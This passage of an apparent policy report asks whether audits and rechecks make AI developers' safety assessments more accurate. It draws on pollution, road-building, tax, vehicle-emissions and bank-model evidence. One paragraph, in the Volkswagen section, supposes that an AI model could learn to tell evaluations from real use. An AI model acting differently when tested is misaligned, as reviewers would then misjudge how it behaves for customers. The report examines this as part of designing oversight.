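Under one policy, the auditor checked every remaining round as soon as it found a suspicious gap. This policy also failed against the company that knew the regular audit dates, because the auditor never saw a gap. When the auditor instead drew the dates at random and kept them secret, it caught the company in all 30 runs, whether the company overstated every report or tried to guess which rounds would not be audited.

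A public random draw would help bind a regulator to its audit rate. The regulator can still preserve secrecy by publishing the rate and method in advance but making the draw only after developers have filed their reports. Surprise is harder to arrange before a release, when the reviewer needs the developer's help to get access. Once a product is on sale, the reviewer can open an ordinary account and test the safeguards without telling anyone.

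Burnat and Davidson do not claim that real companies behave like their simulated ones. The simulation has no profits or penalties, and its companies follow fixed instructions even after they are caught. It shows which audit policies a given trick would defeat, but not how often real companies try it.

### Claims too vague to contradict

Reporting a smaller sample helps a company hide an overstatement because the auditor has to allow for more sampling error. When the true rate is near 50%, the auditor in the simulation flags any gap above 3.1 percentage points if the company reports 1,000 cases, but only gaps above 9.8 points if it reports 100. An overstatement of five points therefore passes every time with the smaller sample. Requiring at least 500 cases exposes this tactic at the first audit, but it would also flag an honest company that had only 100 cases to report.

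A developer gets the same protection by writing "no clear evidence of meaningful help" after a trial with ten novices in each group, because almost any result from a trial that small would fit that description.

A rule on required content can remove this protection, for example by making developers state the largest effect that their trial failed to rule out. The developer in the example would then have to disclose that the model might improve a novice's score by about 0.9 standard deviations, even if the trial had measured no difference. To lower that figure to 0.2, it would need roughly 190 novices in each group. It might well decide that a trial of that size was too expensive, but readers would at least know how little the small trial had shown.

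Rules of this kind always leave some room for judgement. Bischof, Elfers and Rudolf (2023) explain in *Can supervisors enforce transparent accounting* that when bank managers use their discretion within the accounting rules, supervisors cannot force them to report differently and have to rely on informal pressure. A reviewer would be in much the same position if a safety standard required a "reasonable" estimate of risk.

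### Not testing, so as not to know

A developer can also avoid an awkward finding by not looking for one. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) discusses this problem in the EPA's self-audit policy. A company often has to investigate itself to find a violation, but investigating may make the regulator more likely to find it too. An unhappy employee might report what the company discovered, and the records might later serve as evidence against the company. Even if these fears are exaggerated, they can deter a company from investigating.

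Suppose a $3m trial has a 30% chance of showing that a model is riskier than its developer hoped, and reporting this result honestly would cost the developer $100m in lost sales. If the law punishes only statements the developer knew to be false, skipping the trial saves it $33m on average. The developer can then truthfully say that it has seen no evidence of danger.

A duty to test removes this option, and enforcing it takes a relatively small penalty because a missing trial is easy to spot. If a regulator reviews one assessment in five and always notices a missing trial, a penalty above $165m is enough to make the developer run the trial. Deterring misstatements in the earlier example took a $1bn penalty because the reviewer caught only half of them. The regulator still needs the larger penalty to make the developer report the result honestly.

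The developer could respond with a trial so easy to pass that it would reveal nothing. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal would help by letting regulators stop development when a developer fails to justify its assumptions, so a weak trial would no longer count as evidence of safety.

Regulators can also make finding a problem less painful by reducing the penalty for companies that report it themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that this need not weaken deterrence. In their model, a violator who keeps quiet pays a sanction s if caught, which happens with probability p. One who confesses pays a smaller sum r for certain. Violators will confess as long as r is no greater than p·s.

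If the regulator sets the fine for confessing (r) equal to the chance of getting caught times the full fine (p·s), the violation costs the same on average as it did before, so just as many people are deterred. With a full fine of $1bn and a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, a violator who confessed would pay $100m. That is a 90% discount on the full fine, but it is also the amount a violator who kept quiet would expect to lose.

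The regulator saves money because it does not have to investigate developers who confess. If 30 of 100 developers have a misstatement to report and none confess, a regulator that audits one in five at $2m each carries out 20 audits for $40m. If all 30 confess, it audits one in five of the remaining 70, which costs $28m. It still has to do those audits, since developers confess only because they might otherwise be caught. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they swap a small chance of a huge fine for a known cost.

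In Kaplow and Shavell's model, violators already know what they have done. A developer that has to look for its own mistakes needs a somewhat larger reduction in the penalty for confessing. Suppose the regulator penalises wrong conclusions even when they are innocent, so that an undiscovered error costs the developer $100m on average. If a $3m test has a 30% chance of revealing such an error, the test is worth running only if the penalty for confessing is below $90m. If confessing also cost $100m, the developer would spend $3m on the test and gain nothing.

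But if the penalty after confessing were $90m, a developer could knowingly understate the risk, earn $100m from an early launch and then confess at a profit. The lower penalty should therefore apply only to errors that the developer did not know about when it wrote the assessment. The EPA's policy has somewhat similar conditions. As Stafford explains in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, it reduces or waives civil penalties for violations that a facility finds through a documented self-audit, discloses and corrects within 60 days.

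The policy's record suggests that leniency works best for small problems. Pfaff and Sanchirico argue that companies tend not to use the policy for significant violations because its terms are a bad deal for them. Similarly, an AI developer would probably report a scoring error, but if correcting an error meant withdrawing its main product, it might not report it even if the fine were waived completely.

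### Leaving the mistakes to the reviewer

When a developer relies on a reviewer to catch errors, more of them can remain. Suppose an error that reaches the public costs the developer $100m, and an $8m trial would cut the chance of an error from 30% to 20%. Without outside review, the trial saves the developer an average of $10m for its $8m cost, so the developer runs it, and 20% of its assessments are wrong at release.

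If a reviewer finds a quarter of all errors before release and has them corrected at no cost to the developer, the trial saves only $7.5m, so the developer skips it. Its first assessments are then wrong 30% of the time, and 22.5% are still wrong at release, after the reviewer's corrections. The public is worse off than it was without a reviewer. A reviewer who found half of the errors would make up for the lost effort by bringing the figure down to 15%, but the first assessments would be no more accurate.

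The remedy is to keep the developer liable for errors in its own assessment even when someone else finds them in time. In this example, a charge of just over $20m for each error the reviewer catches would make the trial worthwhile again. Errors at release would then fall to 15% even with the weaker reviewer. The developer should also remain liable for errors the reviewer misses, because otherwise a favourable review would shield it from liability for them.

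*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies free-riding between two companies. A general-purpose developer builds a model and invests in its safety. A specialist, such as a company that adapts the model for hospitals, then adds its own investment in safety, and the two share the revenue. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both.

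In the simplest example, the general-purpose developer and the specialist each contribute 0.25 to safety on an arbitrary scale, so the finished product reaches 0.5 without any regulation. Suppose the law requires the specialist, but not the developer, to bring the product to at least 0.45. The developer can stop investing in safety altogether, because the specialist has to make up the difference before it can sell the product. The specialist does only enough to meet the required minimum, so the product ends up at 0.45, less safe than it was without regulation.

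In Laufer and colleagues' model, "weak" regulation sets a low legal minimum, but the penalties for missing it are strict, and neither the general-purpose developer nor the specialist can hide anything from the regulator. The model includes no audits or safety reports, so it doesn't show whether rare or shallow checks make developers' assessments worse. Laufer and colleagues find that regulation can backfire when it applies to the specialist or to both companies, but not when it applies to the general-purpose developer alone. The part that applies to audits is the incentive to do less when the law makes somebody else responsible for the shortfall. An audit law could create that incentive if it made the auditor answer for an AI system's safety in the developer's place.

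## What have field experiments found?

In theory, the prospect of a check can make a first assessment more accurate, make it less accurate or have no effect. No published experiment seems to have tested this by telling randomly selected AI developers to expect a re-evaluation, but researchers have run similar experiments with pollution auditors, village road builders and taxpayers.

### Pollution readings in Gujarat

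*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the field experiment closest to this question. Since 1996, certain highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit report. The plant hires and pays a private auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and water, and files the readings with the state regulator. These audits resemble a developer's first assessment more than an outside review, because the plant chose the auditor and hardly anyone checked the report afterwards.

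Under the rules, an auditor who filed false readings could lose the right to work, but the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and reviewed them as little more than a formality. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors had presumably skipped measurements and made up the numbers.

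The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. About half of them, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They had engineering colleges backcheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the rate but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
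- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced backchecks at some of the plants under the old system. The researchers did not pass these results to the regulator or use them to set anyone's pay. They could therefore check reports written with and without the new arrangements against an independent measure.

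Under the old system, auditors reported airborne particle levels between 75% and 100% of the legal limit at 73% of plants. The backchecks found levels in that range at only 19%. Auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit, while the backchecks found that 59% were.

Across all pollutants, about 56% of backcheck readings were within the limits. Auditors reported compliance for a further 29% of readings, and Duflo and colleagues count these reports as false. Some may have been true when the auditor took the reading, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and may have cut their emissions for the day. But this does not explain well why so many readings were just under the limit, because plants cannot control their emissions that precisely.

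The new arrangements cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some auditors still misreported their readings. They placed 39% of the treated plants in the narrow band for airborne particles, while the backchecks placed 14% there.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a treated plant than at an untreated one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. This is encouraging for AI, where few people can assess a frontier model and a regulator could not easily replace them.

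About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treated plants than at the others. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

How the regulator penalized plants probably explains this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where its own inspectors found a plant up to 50% over the limit, but in over 70% of cases where they found more than ten times the limit. An accurate report therefore put only the worst polluters at serious risk of these penalties. The average effect also depends on a few extreme readings at untreated plants. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo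 and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

### What did the backchecks contribute?

The researchers tested the four changes as one package, so the 80% fall cannot be attributed to backchecks alone. It is the combined effect of backchecks, random assignment, central pay and the accuracy bonus.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and backchecks would provide only weak incentives for accurate reporting. If the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, a randomly assigned auditor would still be tempted to invent the readings. Without backchecks, auditors could take the higher fee without changing how they audit.

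The study has some suggestive evidence about the effects of the separate parts, but it doesn't come from the random assignment. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, reported pollution at treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, after falling for most of the first year. This suggests that the bonus had an effect beyond that of the other changes. Auditors who had recently had a client backchecked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they now thought a backcheck could happen there too. This is the closest the study comes to isolating the effect of backchecks, and Duflo and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

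A 20% backcheck rate may also be too low for AI developers, because the chance of being checked at least once depends on how many assessments a developer writes. An auditor who visits five plants three times a year makes 15 visits. If each visit has an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%, so almost every such auditor could expect to have some work checked each year. At the same rate, a developer that writes three safety assessments a year would have a 51% chance of avoiding every check. To create a similar expectation, a regulator of AI developers would need to check a much larger share of assessments, or many separate results within each one.

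The same researchers ran a second experiment in Gujarat in which they only increased the number of official inspections. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a companion report by Duflo and colleagues, gives preliminary results. Recently retired staff of the regulator inspected a random half of plants more often, raising inspections from about two to about four a year. These plants received more citations and more threats of closure. Their pollution was about 0.1 standard deviations lower, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

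Duflo and colleagues attribute this result to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty. Their explanation fits the deterrence condition, in which more frequent checks achieve little if they rarely lead to a loss. However, the estimate is imprecise and also compatible with a fall similar in size to the one under the audit reform, so the two results can't be cleanly compared.

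### Announcing an audit before the work starts

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the threat of an audit on its own. He studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road under a national programme, with a typical grant of about $8,800. After the villages had won their funding but before construction began, randomly chosen villages learned that the government's audit agency would definitely audit their project. The others faced the usual chance of about 4%. The auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting, so officials who had stolen money risked disgrace even though prosecutions were rare.

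To estimate what each road had really cost, Olken had engineers dig ten holes in it after construction and measure the sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. He also had four short test roads built to find out how much material normally gets lost. He then subtracted the estimated cost from the villages' reported spending to find the share that was missing.

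About 27.7% of road spending was missing in villages without the audit announcement and 19.2% in villages with it. The difference of 8.5 percentage points is borderline statistically significant, and one analysis reduces it to 4.8 points. When Olken included walls, culverts and other small works built with the roads, he found a fall of about nine points in every analysis. The two percentages are less certain than the difference between them, because they depend on an estimate of normal losses from test roads.

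This is unusually good evidence of anticipation because the engineers measured the roads before the final audits, so those audits could not have affected the measurements. Auditors had already visited one village in each treated subdistrict during construction, but Olken found no significant difference between these villages and those still waiting for their first audit. He concludes that the threat of an audit, rather than any corrections the auditors imposed, reduced the missing spending.

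The villages did not respond by admitting to theft. They had to account for the whole grant, so their reported total could not fall, and their accounts could become more accurate only if more of the money went into the road. Olken's estimates suggest that this happened, although they are imprecise. Similarly, an AI developer could improve a model's safeguards until its claim about them was true. That would be welcome, but it is different from admitting that a model is more dangerous than the company had hoped. The Gujarat experiment offers better evidence about that kind of admission, because the auditors there reported more bad news.

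Nearly a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain, which Olken attributes to the auditors rarely being able to prove theft. They reported a problem in 90% of villages, but most problems concerned paperwork. Half the villages had not kept the daily spending ledger correctly, and 38% had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers. Few findings, if any, would have supported a prosecution. The audits seem to have worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that the missing share there fell to about 6%. He did not assign election dates at random, so this is weaker evidence than the main result, but it suggests that the consequences of a finding matter as well as the chance of an audit.

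The experiment also shows that misreporting tends to occur where it is hard to check. Even without the announcement, villages reported the prices of materials almost exactly right but exaggerated the quantities. Anyone can ask a supplier what sand costs, but checking how much of it is under a road requires digging. In the villages that expected an audit, officials gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not examine. An AI developer that expects a rerun of its tests could likewise report its scores accurately but put little effort into drawing out the model's abilities.

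A later re-analysis raises the possibility that official audits displace other scrutiny. Olken also invited more villagers to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and gave some of them anonymous comment forms. On average, neither measurably changed how much money went missing. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a working paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, find that these measures had a large effect in villages without an audit, but none in villages with one. It is speculative, but employees and independent researchers might likewise check an AI developer's claims less closely once they thought a regulator was doing so, which would reduce the net benefit of an audit law.

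### Warning letters to taxpayers

A tax return is a first assessment that the tax authority may re-examine, and the authority can vary the threat of an audit cheaply by sending letters. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. In the first year, the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters to random members of both groups, warning some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of being audited.

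The letters raised reported income, and Kleven and colleagues found a larger effect when the stated probability was higher. This adds to the Indonesian experiment, which compared only a very low probability with certainty. People who had been audited the year before also reported more income on their next return. Kleven and colleagues infer that the audit made them think they were more likely to get caught. A credible record of past checks may therefore partly substitute for a new threat of checks.

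The gap in evasion between types of income was even larger than the effect of the letters. The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* reports that the audits found an evasion rate of 0.3% for income that a third party, such as an employer, also reported to the authority, and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported about 95% of all income, so most Danes had little chance to cheat. Kleven and colleagues explain the results by adding third-party reporting to a standard model of rational tax evasion. In their model, people evade where the authority has no second source, and a threat of audit changes their reports there because an audit could reveal something new.

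Some facts about an AI system could have a second source of this kind. If a cloud company reported how much computing power a developer had used to train a model, the developer would gain little by giving a different figure. But nobody outside the developer has an independent record of how dangerous its staff believe the model to be.

In *Taxpayer Response to an Increased Probability of Audit*, Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian (2001) studied 1,724 randomly chosen Minnesota taxpayers who learned by letter that the authorities would closely examine the returns they were about to file. The letter gave no numerical probability but implied that an examination was certain. Compared with taxpayers who got no letter, those with low and middle incomes increased the tax they reported from the year before. The increase was largest among people with business or farm income, who had more opportunity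 to evade. The warning backfired among high-income taxpayers, whose reported tax fell sharply relative to the comparison group.

The suggested explanation is that wealthy taxpayers see an audit as a negotiation. An audit of complicated finances does not simply reveal the correct tax, so taxpayers who expect to bargain have a reason to start with a low figure. The letter may also have prompted some of them to hire advisers who found lawful deductions. The researchers could see how much tax people reported but not how much they owed, so the returns that reported less tax were not necessarily less accurate.

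A large AI developer is more like these taxpayers than like a village official or a Danish employee. It has lawyers and complicated evidence, and the correct answer is often open to argument. If it expects a reviewer to raise its risk estimate whatever it writes, it may start with a lower estimate than its staff believe. A regulator could discourage this by penalising the developer for an unsupported first estimate, even if the two sides later agree on a better one.

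### Which AI claims resemble these reports?

In Gujarat, engineers could return ten days later and measure the same pollutant at the same outlet by the same method. How well the results apply to a particular claim about an AI system depends on whether a reviewer can repeat the measurement behind it in a similar way.

| Developer's claim | What a reviewer could compare it with | Nearest match in the experiments |
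|---|---|---|
| The model scored 0.58 on a virology quiz | A repeat of the quiz | Pollution readings |
| Twenty novices completed the trial | The participant list and payment records | Wages paid on the road project |
| The model refuses 90% of dangerous requests | Fresh requests of the same kind | Pollution readings, if the kind is clearly defined |
| The model gives novices no meaningful help | A larger trial, plus a judgement about what counts as meaningful | Wealthy taxpayers' returns |
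| The risk of catastrophe is very low | Expert opinion and evidence for the assumptions | None |

For the first three claims, the experiments are decent evidence that a developer would report more accurately if it expected a competent check with consequences, but they don't provide a precise estimate of the size of the effect. The 80% fall in Gujarat started from a system so corrupt that auditors often charged less than it cost to take the readings. A developer that already reports its quiz scores correctly has much less room to improve.

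The last claim is a forecast, and a year without a catastrophe provides hardly any evidence of whether it was right. Suppose a developer estimates the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1%, and the true figure is 5%. The chance of a year without one is 99% under the developer's estimate and 95% under the true figure. Even ten such years would be only about one and a half times as likely under the lower risk. The developer would have replaced the model long before anyone could detect the error this way, and waiting for a catastrophe would defeat the purpose of the assessment.

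A reviewer can still examine the assumptions behind a forecast, some of which are factual. For example, Anthropic's risk rating was a judgement, but it depended partly on whether the company's biological filters were running on every platform, which was a factual question. The experiments apply more directly to factual inputs like this than to the rating itself. Separating the factual claims in a risk report from the forecasts would help a regulator see how much of the report a backcheck could cover.

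Giving developers a bonus for accurate forecasts would be risky. The Gujarat bonus rewarded auditors for matching the backcheck, which worked because the backcheck was a good measure of the truth. If a regulator rewarded developers for matching a reviewer's risk estimates, the developers would have a reason to guess what the reviewer believed, even if the reviewer was wrong.

Even measurable claims can be harder to score in AI than in Gujarat. Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest reading could differ from its backcheck by chance. The bonus formula reduced this problem by averaging the differences across nine pollutants. A regulator that repeats a single trial with novices has only one difference, so it can't average out chance. Disagreement about method can matter even more than chance. METR's estimates for the same model ranged from 11 to over 270 hours, depending on the method.

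The experiments also dealt mainly with theft, evasion and invented data. Auditors in Gujarat could become more accurate just by taking the readings and recording them. The results are therefore good evidence about false statements and skipped work, but weak evidence about honest errors caused by a flawed test or an overlooked danger.

None of the experiments followed the reports for long. Duflo and colleagues warn that the backcheckers might have started to collude with the auditors after more than two years, and Olken raises a similar concern about villages getting to know their auditors. There are few AI developers and outside evaluators, and they already deal with each other repeatedly.

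A regulator also could not usefully copy these experiments, because there are few AI developers and it would learn little from splitting five companies into two groups. It could randomise tests instead. Suppose the developers planned 200 safety tests in a year. The regulator could announce at the start that it would repeat some of a randomly chosen 100, say nothing about the other 100, and then secretly repeat a sample from both groups. If the published results were closer to the repeat results in the first group than in the second, the prospect of re-evaluation would be the likely reason. The same staff would run both groups of tests, however, and the experiment would understate the effect if they became more careful with all of them, as some Gujarat auditors apparently did at plants outside the new system.

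## What happened where regulators relied on companies' own tests?

Car makers, banks and aircraft manufacturers assess their own work first, and a regulator may then check their assessments. These arrangements have lasted far longer than any field experiment, with much more money at stake. But they are harder to learn from, because regulators seldom choose at random which companies to check, and the public tends to hear about a company's tests only after something has gone wrong.

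### Cars: repeating the same test

Manufacturers measure the emissions and fuel economy of new cars themselves before selling them in the United States, usually on a pre-production prototype. According to *How Vehicles Are Tested*, the car's drive wheels turn on rollers in a laboratory while the driver follows a set schedule of speeds. The manufacturer sends the results to the EPA, which repeats some of the tests in its own laboratory. The EPA says these *confirmatory tests* equal 10% to 15% of all the tests manufacturers perform. At one time, it chose about two-thirds of them at random and targeted the rest.

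Under the federal rules on the eCFR site, when the EPA repeats a manufacturer's test, the EPA's figure is used for the car even if the two results agree. If the EPA decides not to repeat a test, the manufacturer may have to run a confirmatory test of its own.

A low check rate is more threatening to a company that repeats its mistake, as with the auditors in Gujarat. If the EPA rechecked 10% of tests, it would have an 88% chance of rechecking at least one of 20 tests affected by a bad habit, but only a 10% chance of rechecking a single distorted test.

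In 2012, the EPA audited a Hyundai model, measured lower fuel economy than the company had reported, and extended its inquiry to other models. Hyundai and its affiliate Kia lowered their fuel economy ratings that November. According to WGBH (2014), Hyundai cut the combined rating of a quarter of its 2011–2013 vehicles by one or two miles per gallon. Gardner Business Media's *Hyundai, Kia to Pay Record Fine for Overstating Fuel Economy* puts the largest overstatement at six miles per gallon. The Department of Justice said that nearly 1.2 million vehicles would together emit about 4.75 million tonnes more greenhouse gas than the companies had certified.

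The mistake came from a step before the laboratory test. The rollers in that test have to imitate the air resistance and friction that a car meets on the road. The manufacturer supplies the figures for these forces, which it gets by letting the car coast to a lower speed on a track. The government alleged that Hyundai and Kia had picked favourable results from many such runs instead of averaging them. A reviewer who repeats the laboratory test with the manufacturer's road figures will reproduce the error, so she also has to repeat the track test. Similarly, someone who reruns an AI developer's test with the developer's own scoring program will reproduce any mistake in that program.

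In 2014, Hyundai and Kia agreed to pay a civil penalty of $100m, the largest in the history of the Clean Air Act. They also gave up emission credits worth over $200m and agreed to spend about $50m to prevent future violations. According to EPA's *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement* (2014), losing the credits put the companies in the position they would have been in if they had reported accurately. Only the $100m, about $83 a car, was therefore a penalty beyond the loss of what they had gained.

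If the credits had been the whole gain, a penalty of that size would have deterred a company weighing only gains and losses if it expected to get caught more than two-thirds of the time (200/300). In practice, better ratings may also have sold more cars, which would raise the gain, while compensation to customers and bad publicity raised the cost of getting caught. But even a record fine can be small compared with what a company gains from a misstatement.

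The companies promised to change how they assessed their cars by reorganising certification groups, revising test protocols and managing test data better (Courthouse News). Hyundai also said it was forming an independent test group and auditing its 2015 and 2016 models (Autoblog, 2014). These changes could well have made later ratings more accurate, but this case history includes no comparison with similar manufacturers that the EPA left alone. Hyundai acted after it had been caught, so its response is weak evidence of how companies behave when they merely expect a check.

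### Volkswagen and the limits of repetition

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software, known as a *defeat device*, that recognised the official emissions test. It ran the emission controls fully in the laboratory and cut them back on the road. Repeating the test therefore had almost no chance of exposing the cheating, even if the EPA had raised its share of confirmatory tests from 15% to 100%.

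Several of the EPA's other checks had the same weakness. According to EPA's *Vehicle Certification and Compliance Testing*, the laboratory also tests used vehicles, usually between one and seven years old, but again on rollers. EPA's *Manufacturer-Run In-Use Testing Program Data for Light-Duty Vehicles* explains that manufacturers run further tests on cars already in use and submit the results themselves. These programmes can find emission controls that wear out, but they are much less useful against a car that can detect when it is on rollers.

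The evidence came from outside the regulator. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable instruments to diesel cars and drove the cars on ordinary roads. In results published in May 2014, they reported that two Volkswagens emitted about 5 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, depending on the car and the route. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when the researchers had them tested on rollers.

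The researchers had no power over Volkswagen, and for more than a year after they published, the company blamed technical faults. It recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator retested them and still found excess emissions. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device in September 2015, after American regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The road tests had found the discrepancy, but regulators needed the power to block sales to get an honest explanation. In 2017, the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a $2.8bn criminal fine.

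The EPA responded by telling manufacturers that it might test any car under conditions that drivers could reasonably meet in normal use, without saying which conditions it would choose. This makes a defeat device harder to design, but the case cannot show how much the new tests improved the accuracy of manufacturers' own reports. Volkswagen's competitors had also just seen it pay billions, so either the tests or the payments could explain any improvement.

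Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised the test, but an AI model may learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone at the developer intending it. The developer could then report its results honestly, a reviewer could confirm them with the same tests, and both could be wrong about how the model behaves for customers. To find the error, the reviewer would need something like the road test, such as comparing how the model behaves in evaluations and in real use.

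### Banks: when the estimate sets the bill

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, or *capital*, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. Riskier loans require more capital. Regulators multiply each loan by a risk weight and add up the results to get a bank's *risk-weighted assets*. If capital must be at least 8% of risk-weighted assets, a €100m loan with a weight of 50% counts as €50m and requires €4m of capital.

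Under international rules that Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could derive these weights from their own models. The most important input is the probability that a borrower will default within the next year. A supervisor has to approve each model before the bank can use it to set capital. But a bank that estimates a lower probability needs less capital, so it has a financial incentive to underestimate the risk.

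Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) measured the effect of that interest in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. German supervisors approved banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so for a while two banks could lend to the same firm and both estimate its chance of default, while the estimate affected the capital requirement at only one of them. Both banks were predicting the same event, so a consistent gap between their estimates could not come from differences between borrowers.

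The estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they affected capital. For a typical firm, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. The result held when the researchers controlled for differences between banks in each year. This evidence is causal and is the strongest from any of the three industries.

Other findings make it less likely that the banks were just too optimistic. They charged at least as much interest on the loans with low estimates as on the others, which suggests that they knew about the risk. They understated risk most where doing so saved the most capital, and banks that were short of capital reported lower default probabilities even for the same firm. Banks also understated risk more under a version of the rules that let them supply more of the inputs. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these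 loans by €34.7bn, or 76%.

Banks did not noticeably lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system, so a supervisor looking for sudden revisions would have missed the problem. In 2009, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. A model can apparently become less accurate once the bank has a stake in its output, even if the bank does not revise its existing estimates.

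The study measures what happened when banks' estimates began to affect their capital requirements. It does not measure the effect of adding or removing a review, because the banks answered to a supervisor throughout. The result is still a warning for AI regulation. A test that researchers used only to learn about a model may give less accurate scores once those scores decide whether the developer may release the model, and approving the test in advance may not prevent this.

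Supervisors find such errors hard to spot in one bank's records, probably because a single bank sees too few defaults. Suppose a bank lends to 1,000 firms whose true chance of default is 0.38% a year. It should expect 3.8 defaults. If its estimate is a quarter too low, it will predict 2.9, but chance alone typically moves the yearly number by about two in either direction. With 100,000 firms, the expected number is 380 and the prediction is 285, while chance typically moves the total by only about 20 if defaults are independent. In practice, defaults tend to cluster in recessions, which makes the errors harder to detect. Pooled data can still reveal a bias that no single bank's results would prove. A regulator that collected comparable results from every AI developer might be able to detect bias in the same way, at least for tests that produce many results.

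### The European Central Bank looks again

In 2016, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, began a second, much more thorough review of banks' internal models. According to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), its teams carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019. They examined almost all the models for market risk, which covers trading losses, and for the risk that a trading partner fails. The credit models they examined covered 66% of the lending in the review's scope.

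The teams used a published guide to the rules, standard data requests and common techniques. Experts from the ECB and national authorities then compared the reports so that similar faults would lead to similar findings. This was costly, but it let reviewers see how dozens of other banks handled the same problem, which made it harder for a bank to pass off an unusual choice as normal practice.

The review produced more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them severe. Of the investigations that examined banks' estimates of their losses when consumer and small-business borrowers default, 95% produced at least one severe finding on those estimates. The ECB attributes some findings to unclear rules and past differences between countries, so a finding does not necessarily mean that a bank made a misstatement, let alone a dishonest one.

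Some of the faults were basic mistakes in averaging. Banks have to calculate a long-run default rate by averaging the rates for individual years. In the ECB's example, a bank grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years while its yearly default rate falls from 5% to 2.3%. The correct average is 3.1%. Several investigations found banks dividing all defaults by all borrowers instead, which gives 2.7% here because the years with lower default rates had more borrowers. Using only recent years can also make the rate too low. In another example, the average is 1.6% over 13 years but 0.8% over the last five, which leave out the financial crisis. Both methods look reasonable, and an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would approve them.

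The ECB could order a bank to change its calculation when the rules prescribed a method, but when banks were free to design their own approach, it more often asked them to document and justify it. AI developers currently have a great deal of this freedom, so a reviewer who disagrees with a developer's method may get the developer to explain it at greater length but not to change the result.

The review led to 253 decisions, 74% of which contained at least one limitation, such as a ban on using a model for certain loans or an addition to its output. The ECB estimated that these limitations and the model changes it approved would raise risk-weighted assets under the reviewed models by 12%, or about €275bn, which corresponds to €22bn of capital at the 8% minimum. The 12% is compatible with the 76% that Behn and colleagues calculated, because they compared German loan estimates with actual defaults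 over a period that included the financial crisis, while the ECB added up its own corrections across many kinds of model several years later.

The limitations raised a bank's capital requirement only from then on, so the bank kept whatever it had gained from holding too little capital before, which weakened them as a deterrent. The treatment of market risk was better designed. The requirement is a multiple, starting at three, of the losses that the bank's model predicts, and the ECB increased the multiple according to the number and severity of the faults that the bank had not yet fixed. The average increase was 0.63 for the main estimate, which raised that part of the requirement 21% above the basic level. Eight banks had a lower multiple after the review than before it.

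A bank under this system pays more until it fixes a fault. A similar rule for AI could require extra safeguards in proportion to the unresolved faults in a developer's assessment, so regulators would not have to choose between approving a flawed assessment and blocking the model.

It is unclear whether the review improved the banks' own first assessments. The ECB reports that loss estimates for large companies became much less varied across banks, but it got this result by applying its own limitations to the banks' figures in a simulation, so the result shows correction by the reviewer. Banks had known about the review since early 2016, and some may have improved their models because they expected scrutiny. Others may have needed to change their models anyway, as the ECB combined 81 of the 200 investigations with banks' requests to approve new or changed models.

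The credit models that the ECB did not review are a poor comparison group, because it chose to review the models that covered the most lending or seemed to perform badly. If the reviewed models later improved more than the rest, this might be because they had more room to improve.

### Aircraft: the company on both sides of the check

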